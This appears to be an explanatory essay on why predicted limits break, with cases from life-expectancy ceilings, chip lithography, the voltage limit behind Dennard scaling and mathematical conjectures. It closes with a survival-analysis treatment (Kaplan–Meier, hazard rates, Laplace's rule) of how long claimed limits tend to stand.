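The usual measure of life expectancy can mislead because it combines the death rates of people of all ages in a single year. A bad epidemic makes it drop sharply, even if most people alive at the time go on to live long lives. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead examines the average lifespan of each cohort, meaning all the people born in a country in the same year.

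For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so the researchers used six methods to forecast the remaining death rates for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

| | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000, by forecasting method | Reduction |
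|---|---|---|---|
| Best country | 0.46 years per birth year | 0.22 to 0.29 | 37 to 52% |
| Median country | 0.48 years per birth year | 0.20 to 0.27 | 44 to 58% |

None of the six methods gave any of these cohorts an average life of 100 years.

One objection to these forecasts is that mortality forecasters have been too pessimistic before. To test how much this mattered, Andrade and colleagues used five of the methods to forecast the average lifespan of people born between 1919 and 1938, for whom the outcome is known. Lee–Carter, a standard method, was 2.37 years too low. For people born in the following twenty years, it predicted an average lifespan 3.01 years below the old trend, and an error as large as the earlier one could explain 79 per cent of that shortfall. Another method was off by only 0.36 years for the earlier group but still predicted a shortfall of 2.75 years for the later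 one. Its earlier error could explain only 13 per cent of that.

The test was less reassuring for the median country. One method's past error there was 0.86 years, slightly more than the 0.79-year shortfall it now predicted, so that method alone can't show that life expectancy gains are slowing in that country.

Splitting the slowdown by age gives better evidence. In Switzerland, more than half of it came from children under five, and 70 per cent from people under 20. Everyone in the study had already passed those ages, so that part of the slowdown didn't depend on a forecast. When the researchers assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast in future, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier cohorts.

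The slowdown is weak evidence for a biological limit, because people over 60 accounted for only 5 per cent of it. A limit set by ageing should show up mainly in that age group. Andrade and colleagues say that their results neither support nor refute such a limit.

### What happened to Olshansky's ceiling

Olshansky told Scientific American that the data had confirmed his 1990 paper, calling the result "a definitive yes." Its claims have not all held up equally well. The paper predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine advanced faster, and they did slow in most of the longest-lived countries.

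The paper also called it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85 years. In the data that Spijker and colleagues used, Japan had reached 84.5 years for men and women combined, half a year below that limit. Hong Kong, if counted separately, may already have passed it, since its population lives longer than Japan's.

The third claim was that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without major breakthroughs in controlling ageing. Japanese women passed that figure in 1996 without any such breakthrough, so the claim was wrong.

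Oeppen and Vaupel used this third claim when they listed the limit in Olshansky's paper as broken. If they had used the paper's figure of 85 years, the limit would have counted as unbroken in 2002. Anyone who counts claimed limits therefore has to decide in advance which number to take from each publication.

### The longest individual life

A limit on average lifespan is different from a limit on how long any one person can live. If one of two people dies at 40 and the other at 100, their average is 70. If the first lives to 90 instead, the average rises to 95, but the longest life is still 100.

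The oldest person whose age researchers have verified was Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016) concluded in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* that human lifespan had reached its natural limit. The Scientist's *Study* reports that they found life expectancy had risen steadily over the past century, while the odds of living past 100 levelled off in the 1990s. Others repeated their analysis with the same data and found that the limit was rising rapidly.

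According to Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits*, Wilmoth had already called the common belief in a maximum lifespan of about 120 years a legend that scientists created by quoting each other. In Sweden, which has excellent records, the highest age at death had been rising since the 1860s. Part of the increase came from population growth, since a larger population is more likely to include someone who lives exceptionally long, but most came from better survival after 70.

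A strict maximum of, say, 125 years would also be strange, because a person could live to that age but not one day longer. The risk of dying would have to rise sharply just before then. Wilmoth found no sign of this in the death rates, which kept rising with age but more slowly after about 75 or 80. Still, so few people live past 110 that a sharp rise beyond that age could have gone undetected.

In 2017 the statisticians Rootzén and Zholud analysed data on people who had lived past 110. They found that the risk of dying was roughly one in two each year and did not rise further with age, which implied that there was no maximum age. If the risk is exactly one half, only one in 2¹², or 4,096, of the people who reach 110 will live to 122, Calment's age when she died. Her record could therefore stand for decades whether or not there is a maximum, so the fact that it still stands does little to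 settle the dispute.

### One trend, many ceilings

Suppose ten demographers in 1950 had each published a ceiling between one and three years above the record life expectancy. If the record had kept rising by 0.243 years per year, it would have passed all ten ceilings within about 12 years. A list of broken limits would show ten failures out of ten, although all had the same cause, the continued rise of life expectancy. If the rise had stopped in 1950, all ten ceilings would have held.

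The ceilings on life expectancy that Oeppen and Vaupel collected were spread over six decades. Life expectancy could have stopped rising in any of them, so together the ceilings provide somewhat more evidence than a single observation, but far less than the same number of ceilings on unrelated quantities would. Treating each as a separate failure is close to the turnover fallacy, in which repeated changes in one seat on a company's board are counted as if they were changes in different seats.

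The broken ceilings also did not show that the rise would continue at the same pace. Oeppen and Vaupel thought it reasonable to extend their trend line, which would have taken record life expectancy to 100 years in about six decades. Some forecasts by officials who expected a slowdown were far too low.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928: life expectancy will never exceed 64.75 years | Women in New Zealand had reached 65.93 in 1921 |
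| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990: no more than 35 further years at age 50 | Japanese women passed this in 1996 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990: an average above 85 is highly unlikely | Japan had reached 84.5 by about 2020 |
| Japanese government, 1997: 82.95 years for both sexes in 2050 | Japan had passed this by 2013, at least 37 years early |
| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002: the record for women keeps rising by a quarter of a year per year, to about 90 in 2019 | About 87 |

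According to figures from Spijker and colleagues, someone who discounted every ceiling in 2002 would have been right to expect Japanese women's life expectancy to pass 85, but less than two decades later would have overestimated it by about three years. The Japanese government correctly expected slower progress but set its forecast too low. Japan had passed the government's figure for 2050 by 2013.

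## Predicted limits in chip manufacturing

Demographers often set their ceilings just above the current record, and engineers made a similar mistake about how small a pattern light could print on a chip. But the chip industry also hit a voltage limit that engineers had known about since 1974. That limit ended the rapid rise in processor speeds, and it still applies to conventional transistors.

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and they pattern each layer using optical lithography. They coat the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lens projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto the resist, and a developer washes away the parts that the light reached. Finer patterns make smaller transistors, which switch faster and use less energy.

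### The predicted end of optical lithography

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Henderson of MIT compared the predicted limits of optical lithography with what the machines achieved. Her data covered the development costs and sales of every product that makers of these machines worked on between 1962 and 1986, and she interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry.

Starting in 1977, experts confidently predicted that lithography using X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths than light, would soon replace optical lithography. In 1982 a trade magazine described X-ray lithography as "Optical's Heir". Optical machines still dominated production 17 years after the first predictions.

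Henderson used this technology as an example because it had lasted so much longer than expected. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often such predictions fail, but it shows in detail why one did.

The prediction rested on a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

resolution = k₁ λ / NA

λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens, as in Abbe's formula for microscopes. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the quality of the resist and how well the factory controls the process.

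The machines of the late 1970s used light of 436 nm. With an NA of about 0.167 and a k₁ of about 1, they could print features of 2.6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 240 nm, so they put the limit at 240 nm / 0.167, or 1.44 µm.

Experts thought that lenses could not get much larger, partly because most machines of the time formed the image with curved mirrors. It was very hard to raise the numerical aperture (NA) of such a machine above 0.167. Experts also thought that the science of glass lenses had little room left for improvement.

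The third reason was focus. A larger lens gives a sharper image, but the image stays sharp over a shorter distance above and below the wafer's surface. This distance, the depth of focus, is

depth of focus = k₂ λ / NA²

where k₂ is 0.5. If k₁ is 1, dividing this by the resolution gives a ratio of 0.5/NA. In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the resolution, to leave room for error. That required an NA of no more than 0.5/3, which is again 0.167.

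All three reasons failed within a few years. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them. Nikon and Canon entered the industry soon after and made advances in lens design that Western firms took years to match. Chipmakers also learned to control focus so well that they could accept a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.5.

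Then k₁ fell too, because of better resists and tighter control of the process. The table shows what each change did to the limit.

| | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 µm |
| Predicted limit | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| With larger lenses | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| With better processes, in factories | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 µm |
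| With better processes, in laboratories | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

Some laboratories had pushed k₁ slightly below 0.5. By the time of Henderson's paper, experts put the limit at about 0.2 µm, a seventh of the original figure, and expected the industry to reach it within three or four years.

According to Henderson, engineers had spent so long improving one kind of machine that they mistook its current performance for an absolute limit. The formula was correct throughout, but the numbers they put into it came from the lenses and factories of the day. She also concluded that any limit predicted from the internal logic of a technology is likely to be misleading. Evidence from one industry can't support such a general claim, and two later limits in the same industry count against it.

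### The forecasts continue

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore doubted that conventional optics would work comfortably at 0.18 µm and saw no way for them to go further. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought this time was different because almost every material absorbs light of the wavelengths needed for finer patterns.

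In a trade article, Resor describes an industry plan from the 1990s in which optical lithography would end just after 0.13 µm. That plan was also soon out of date. In early 2002 another expert wrote that optical lithography would not reach the 45 nm generation "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". Rothschild quoted this in *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* in 2010, when optical machines were already making 45 nm chips.

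Such an invention had come when engineers began to fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which raises the numerical aperture. The 2002 forecast was therefore right as worded, but anyone who took it as a reason to give up on optical machines would have been wrong.

These forecasts were all about a single technology, so, like the ceilings on life expectancy, they were not independent. One advance in lenses could prove several of them wrong at once.

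### The floor for a single exposure

The k₁ factor in the formula does have a firm lower limit of 0.25 when a machine prints a regular row of lines in one exposure, however good the process is. The lines on the mask split the light into beams that leave at different angles, and the lens has to bring at least two of these beams together on the wafer to reproduce the lines. The steepest beams the lens can handle give the closest lines, which are λ/(2NA) apart. Engineers quote half that distance, the half-pitch, so its smallest possible value is λ/(4NA), which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.25.

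In 2001 Dennis Buss of Texas Instruments used this floor to predict how far machines with 193 nm light could go. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry's problems, solutions exposed at lithography's annual showcase* (2001), his answer was 70 nm. That figure implies an NA of about 0.69, since 0.25 × 193 / 0.69 is 70. With water under the lens, the NA reached 1.35, and the same floor then gave

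0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

Buss had combined a limit set by physics with an assumption about lenses, and only the assumption failed. By 2010 the best machines had a k₁ of 0.27 and printed lines with a half-pitch of 38 nm. A 2026 abstract by Goossens gives a k₁ just below 0.30 for the most critical layers that chipmakers now print with the same kind of light. Nobody has got below 0.25 with an ordinary single exposure.

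Some other attempts to improve the formula's numbers failed. From 1997 to 2003 the industry worked on machines that used 157 nm light, but it gave up because of problems with materials, including the cost of growing crystals for the lenses. Researchers also looked for liquids that bend light more strongly than water, but the transparent ones they found offered too small a gain to justify the investment. Rothschild concluded that the method that last succeeded is not always the one to develop further.

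Chipmakers got past the floor by no longer relying on a single exposure to form the whole pattern. In one kind of double patterning, they print a row of lines, then print a second row in the gaps. In another, they print one row, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line itself. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the spacing. If the first row had a k₁ of 0.30, the final pattern has an effective k₁ of 0.15, although the exposure itself stayed above 0.25.

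This bypassed the floor, but each extra step takes time and costs money, and a small error in lining up two exposures makes the spacing uneven. Rothschild warned in 2010 that it would be risky to expect repeated patterning to work below a half-pitch of about 23 nm. Six years later, Donis Flagello of Nikon's research company reported that factories were printing features one-twentieth as wide as the wavelength, or about 10 nm, and wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that "nobody predicted this".

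### Extreme ultraviolet light

The other way past 36 nm was to use a much shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.4 nm, and EUV machines use mirrors because glass would absorb the light. The standard machines have an NA of 0.33, so the k₁ floor limits them to a half-pitch of about 10 nm. Samavedam's slides in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* show lines with a half-pitch of 14 nm from a single exposure. That corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.34, so EUV could still print somewhat finer lines before reaching the floor.

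The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has since raised the NA to 0.55. This "High NA" version can print features about 40 per cent smaller, as the formula predicts, since 0.33/0.55 is 0.6. On 15 July 2026, ASML announced the first use of High NA machines in volume production, reporting that Intel was printing some layers of a laptop processor with them (Futurum Group, *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?*, 2026). In September, ASML (2026) put the total at more than a million wafers, including those used for testing and research.

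Other chipmakers are following more slowly. According to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start in 2028 and TSMC in 2030. TSMC had doubted that the machines were worth $400 million each, about twice the price of the standard version. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, also thinks adoption now depends more on cost than on optics.

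Moore had expected money to control the pace of progress. In 1968 a typical piece of chipmaking equipment cost about $12,000, and in 1995 he thought that a production tool would soon cost $12 million. His forecast about money has proved more accurate than his doubts about optics.

Chipmakers still print many layers of their most advanced chips with the older machines, which use 193 nm light and water under the lens. They use EUV for the finest layers.

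### Why the voltage stopped falling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and its voltages by the same factor, a chip's power per unit area stays the same. This second benefit of smaller transistors, known as Dennard scaling, lasted until the mid-2000s.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the arithmetic. Each generation typically shrank every length by a factor of 1.4, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch depends on the capacitance, which falls with length, and on the square of the voltage. If the voltage also falls by a factor of 1.4, each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy, which exactly offsets the increase in the number and speed of the transistors. The table shows what changes if the voltage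 stays the same.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Energy per switch | 2.7 times less | 1.4 times less |
| Power per unit area | Unchanged | Doubled |

Chipmakers did not follow the rule strictly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell roughly in step with transistor size until the 130 nm generation. By the 90 nm generation it was 1 to 1.2 volts, and it nearly stopped falling. Lammers reports that TSMC's recent N2 transistors work especially well below 0.6 volts. The voltage therefore fell by about three quarters in roughly a decade, and by at most about half in the next two decades.

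The reason is heat. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, raises or lowers an energy barrier for electrons. When the barrier is high, the transistor is off. But electrons at room temperature have a range of energies, and a few can always get over the barrier. This leakage falls only gradually as the barrier rises. To cut the current by a factor of ten, the gate voltage must change by at least

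(kT/q) ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. None of these gets smaller when the transistor does.

Suppose a transistor turns on at 300 millivolts, its threshold voltage. Lowering the gate voltage to zero can reduce the current tenfold at most five times, so the leakage is at least 1/100,000 of the current at the threshold. If engineers lower the threshold to 180 millivolts, the current can fall tenfold only three times, and the minimum leakage is 100 times larger. In a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors, that leakage wastes a lot of power. Engineers could instead lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold unchanged, but the transistors would become slower.

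Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned this problem. It mattered little for the next thirty years because voltages were far above the minimum. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) concluded that the threshold voltage had reached its best value for the supply voltage in use with the 90 nm generation. Lowering both further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance.

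A second kind of leakage appeared at about the same time and had a different outcome. The insulating layer under the gate had become so thin that electrons passed straight through it. Dennard and colleagues wrote that chipmakers could not thin this layer any further unless a new material succeeded. One succeeded in 2007, when chipmakers replaced silicon dioxide, the old insulator, with compounds such as hafnium oxide, as the blog post *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) recounts. Buss had said in 2001 that the industry would have to abandon silicon dioxide in five years, which was about a year too early.

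### Attempts to beat 60 millivolts

The 60-millivolt limit applies to transistors in which electrons have to climb over a barrier at room temperature. Cooling lowers the limit in proportion to the absolute temperature, to about 20 millivolts at −173 °C. The limit also doesn't apply to transistors in which electrons tunnel through the barrier, or to those with a special layer at the gate that amplifies the effect of the voltage.

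Some of these work in the laboratory. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) mentions an experimental device that needed only 2.3 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Researchers have already bypassed the limit if one such device is enough, but a useful transistor must also carry a large current when on, block it almost completely when off, and work reliably beside billions of others.

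Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*, still describe the limit as a central challenge. They calculated that a transistor made from two layers of graphene could get down to 15 millivolts at room temperature. They did not build it, and in their model it carries only about 100 times as much current when on as when off. Anyone who predicted in 2005 that ordinary processors would not soon return to Dennard scaling has been right for two decades.

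The k₁ floor and the voltage limit both rest on well-tested physics, yet chipmakers got past the k₁ floor within a few years of approaching it. Double patterning needed more steps, but it could use existing machines and didn't change the transistor's operating principle. Getting past the voltage limit requires a transistor that works on a different principle. Judging the two limits only by the strength of their physics would miss this difference.

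### More processors instead of faster ones

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, faster than the transistors improved, because designers also divided the work into shorter steps. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, clock speeds eventually reached 3 gigahertz, or three billion steps per second. But power per unit area had risen about thirtyfold by then, and once the voltage stopped falling, chips could tolerate little more heat. Five more doublings would have given 96 gigahertz, and no processor on sale runs close to that speed.

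Designers put several processors, or cores, on one chip instead. A circuit that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, so it needs less energy for each operation. Two circuits running at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed while using less power, if the work can be divided between them.

In 2006 Dennard and colleagues estimated that, over the two generations from 65 to 32 nm, a multicore chip could come to hold four times as many processors, each about 32 per cent faster, without using more power. It could then do about 5.3 times as much work (4 × 1.32). Under the old rule, each processor would have been twice as fast, and the chip could have done 8 times as much. Multicore chips could therefore recover a large part of the loss, though the estimate assumed that engineers would solve several other problems, such as the variation between transistors.

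A program that can run on only one processor would speed up by just 32 per cent instead of 100. Many programs can divide only part of their work among processors. If a tenth of the work can't be divided, four processors finish in 0.1 + 0.9/4, or 32.5 per cent, of the time that one would take. Because each processor is also 32 per cent faster, the program runs about 4.1 times as fast.

The limit on voltage therefore held while chips kept improving. Someone who predicted in 2005 that clock speeds would stall was right, but would have been wrong to predict that computing would stop improving.

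### What the mistakes cost

By 1994 IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, the main reason was the false belief that optical machines would never print features smaller than 0.25 µm. X-ray lithography also had its own problems, including the need for a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) as its X-ray source and for masks the same size as the finished pattern. Optical masks were about five times larger, which made them easier to produce accurately.

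X-ray lithography also had to compete with optical lithography, which kept improving. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by the time of Henderson's study they would have needed to print features of about 0.1 µm to replace optical machines. Henderson adds that believing in a limit can be partly self-fulfilling, because it moves money from the old technology to the new one. If lens makers had also believed in the limit of 1.44 µm, optical lithography might have stopped improving near that point.

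IBM's investment could have been reasonable even though it lost money. If a working X-ray process would have been worth $5 billion to the company if optics stalled, spending $1 billion on it made sense at any chance of a stall above 20 per cent. The mistake was greatly overestimating that chance, and examining the assumptions behind the 1.44 µm figure would have been a good way to check the estimate.

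People who expected EUV to arrive on time made the opposite mistake. At the 2001 meeting where Buss spoke, a panel heard that the key opportunity to introduce EUV would come in 2003. An editor estimated that having it ready by 2005 would cost roughly $10 billion, and the machines needed to become about 40 times faster. In 2002 Hogan reported that the industry expected its most advanced machines to use EUV by the end of the decade. Forecasters had planned on EUV for the 45 nm generation, but chipmakers made those chips with 193 nm light and later had to pay for the extra steps of multiple patterning.

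In 2016, EUV was still not ready for volume production. Flagello, whose employer's parent company sold the older kind of machine, doubted that EUV would be worth its cost. Chipmakers adopted it for their smallest circuits within a few years of his remarks, and by September 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it could make through 2027, at about $200 million each.

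## How long it takes to get past a limit

Chipmakers got EUV machines more than a decade later than the industry had planned. Anyone who plans around a claimed limit needs to know whether it will break and when that is likely to happen. A limit's time to circumvention is the number of years from its statement to the first working demonstration that breaks it. Averaging this time over limits that have already broken gives too low an estimate for a new limit, because it leaves out every limit that is still standing. The five-year average for ceilings on life expectancy is too low for the same reason.

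Suppose experts announced 100 limits fifty years ago, and each has had a 1 per cent chance of being broken every year. The true average wait is 100 years. About 39 of the limits would have been broken by now, after an average of only 23 years, because none of those 39 can have taken more than fifty. That average leaves out the other 61, which will all take longer than fifty years.

If no one has gotten past a limit yet, statisticians call it a censored case. We know only that the time needed to get past it is longer than its present age. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they developed methods that use the partial data on those patients instead of discarding it.

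### Counting the limits that still stand

The most common of these is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. In an invented set of ten claimed limits, four broke, after 5, 20, 60 and 120 years, and six still stand, at ages 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 and 150. The four broken limits lasted 51 years on average.

The method takes the breaks in order of the limits' age and calculates, for each break, what share of the limits that had reached that age remained unbroken. All ten limits reached the age of 5 and one broke then, so nine tenths survived. The limit that is now 10 years old then leaves the count, because nobody knows whether it will break later. That leaves eight limits that reached the age of 20, and one broke then, so seven eighths survived. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of the share of limits still unbroken at each age.

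| Age at which a limit broke | Limits that had reached that age | Share that survived it | Estimated share of all limits still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 years | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 60 years | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |
| 120 years | 2 | 1/2 | 0.32 |

The median time to get past a limit is 120 years, when the estimated share of limits not yet broken first falls below one half. This is more than twice the average time for the limits that were broken.

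A simpler calculation uses the hazard rate, the chance per year that a limit still standing breaks. If this rate is the same for every limit at every age, we can estimate it by dividing the number of breaks by the total number of years for which the limits stood. The broken limits stood for 205 years altogether and the others have stood for 420, so the rate is

4 / 625 = 0.0064 per year

or about two thirds of 1 per cent. The half-life, the time in which half of the limits break, is ln 2 / 0.0064, or about 108 years.

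Ten cases are too few for either figure to be precise. With only four breaks, the half-life could plausibly be anything from about 40 to 400 years. The last step of the Kaplan–Meier estimate depends on two limits. If the one that broke after 120 years were still standing, the estimate would never fall below 0.63, so it would have no median. Both methods also require that limits that leave the count early are as hard to break as those that stay. That would be false if, for example, experts had become more careful, so that the newest limits were the soundest.

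### How long conjectures stay open

Nobody has a complete dated list of claimed limits in science, but mathematicians keep lists of conjectures, which are statements that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. One of the best known is about "P versus NP", the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.

In December 2010 Arbesman and Courtland, writing in *New Scientist*, put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50 per cent, based on how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 other problems. A reader soon objected that the sample included only solved problems.

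Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them solved and 84 still open. Most of the data fitted a constant chance of about 1 per cent a year that an open conjecture would be solved, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69 years. They put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 per cent, and concluded that the original estimate had been optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

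Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 per cent a year doesn't support their figure of 41 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024 is only about 11 per cent. The chance reaches 41 per cent over the full 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the P versus NP problem, to 2024, but four decades had already passed without a solution. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but this growth would have had to quadruple the rate to make up the difference. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

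Hisano and Sornette found two distortions that affect any list of famous conjectures. The first makes solved problems look easier than they were. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2 per cent a year, so most of those on the list were fairly young, and a young conjecture can count as solved only if somebody solved it quickly. The second makes the wait for a solution look longer. The list had too few conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, probably because such conjectures seldom have time to become famous. For example, if every conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year, the average wait is 100 years, but if conjectures are listed only after staying open for 20 years, the average for those on the list is 120. Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were too poor, and mathematics had changed too much, for firm conclusions.

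AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used the Kaplan–Meier method on a similar list (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The results closely fitted a curve in which an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 0.6 per cent a year of being resolved, which gives a half-life of 117 years.

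Bergal concedes that the half-life is based on conjectures people remember, which may differ from the rest. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the half-life too short, and very hard ones, which would make it too long. Recently solved conjectures probably also get extra attention, and the last hundred years of the curve depend on few cases.

The Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for forgotten cases, because it can include an unbroken limit only if that limit is on the list. Suppose everyone had forgotten the three oldest unbroken limits in the invented example, which are 80, 100 and 150 years old. The remaining seven limits stood for 295 years in total, so the rate would be 4/295 per year and the half-life would be 51 years instead of 108.

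Even a complete list of conjectures would be only a rough guide to how quickly claimed limits are broken, because a conjecture counts as solved whether it is proved or disproved. If a conjecture says that something is impossible, only a disproof breaks the limit. A proof makes the limit permanent, as Lindemann's did for squaring the circle. Suppose mathematicians settle 0.6 per cent of such conjectures each year, and two thirds of the answers confirm the limit. Then only 0.2 per cent of the limits would break each year, and two thirds of the limits would never break.

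Mathematicians also need little equipment. A correct proof settles the question as soon as somebody finds it, whereas Scherzer's corrector for electron lenses worked in theory for half a century before it improved a microscope.

### Idea, demonstration and routine use

Sometimes the wait is very short. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications, so numbers twice as long take four times the work. Around 1956 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. The schoolbook method is about 4,000 years old, and he thought somebody would already have found a better one if it existed, according to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*. The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* calls this reasoning an argument from ignorance.

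Kolmogorov repeated the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in 1960, and within a week a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had refuted it. To multiply 12 by 34, the schoolbook method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba kept the first and last, 3 and 8, and got the sum of the other two from a single product, since (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 3 − 8 = 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8, or 408. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly, and each split cuts the number of multiplications further. Multiplying two numbers of a thousand digits each takes fewer than 57,000 single-digit multiplications instead of a million, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*.

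Computer scientists now suspect a lower limit, proportional to n log n, and an algorithm published in 2019 reaches it. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so this limit is a censored case, meaning it has not been broken but might be later.

The table compares Karatsuba's result with five other broken limits. One concerns perceptrons, an early kind of neural network that could not learn certain simple patterns.

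| Claimed limit | Stated | Way past it proposed | First working demonstration | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail visible with a light microscope | 1873 | 1994 | 1999 | Late 2000s |
| Blur of round electron lenses | 1936 | 1947 | 1997 | 2000s |
| Power from splitting atoms | 1933 | 1933 | 1942 | 1950s |
| Multiplication in about n² steps | 1956 | 1960 | 1960 | Now standard in Python for numbers above about 630 digits |
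| Cutoff rate in communications | 1960s | 1965 | 1993 | Early 2000s |
| Patterns perceptrons can learn | 1969 | Before 1969 | 1986 | 2010s |

These six cases illustrate how the dates can differ. They are not a sample, since all of them are famous limits that broke.

For the light microscope, nearly all of the wait came before anyone had a workable idea. Hell and Wichmann proposed one 121 years after the limit was stated, and a working instrument followed in five. For electron lenses, Scherzer suggested a corrector after only 11 years, but engineers then needed fifty to make one that beat an ordinary electron microscope. A theoretical way past a limit can therefore come shortly before the limit is broken or decades before.

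### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster without a good set of past cases can still use how long the limit has stood. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun had the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before any sunrises were observed, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

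For a limit that has stood for n years, the same reasoning gives a chance of

1 / (n + 2)

that it breaks in the next year. This is the result we would get by adding two imaginary years to the record, one in which the limit broke and one in which it didn't. A limit that has stood for 50 years has a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent.

Under a constant hazard rate, an old limit is as likely to break next year as a new one, but under Laplace's rule it is less likely to. The lower chance makes sense if some limits are much sounder than others. Suppose half of all claimed limits can never break, and the other half have a half-life of 20 years. A new limit then has a 1.7 per cent chance of breaking in its first year. After a century, only one in 32 of the breakable limits is still unbroken, so nearly all the remaining limits are permanent, and a limit of that age has about a 0.1 per cent chance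 of breaking in the next year.

One flaw in the rule is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance that the next decade is quiet too is two thirds. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or about 52 per cent. They recommend a formula that gives the same answer for any unit. After T years without an event, the chance of t more years without one is

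T / (T + t)

A limit that has stood for 50 years therefore has an even chance of standing for another 50. The next table compares this formula with the constant hazard rate from the invented example.

| Present age of the limit | Chance that it breaks within ten years, at a constant 4/625 per year | The same chance under Sevilla and Erdil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 50% |
| 50 years | 6% | 17% |
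| 150 years | 6% | 6% |

The two methods' estimates differ most for young limits. People who argue about AI ceilings also disagree most about the young ones, and many of those ceilings are only a few years old. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula works badly when we have reason to expect a long wait and have been watching for only a short time. The 50 per cent in the first row comes almost entirely from the imaginary success that Laplace's method adds.

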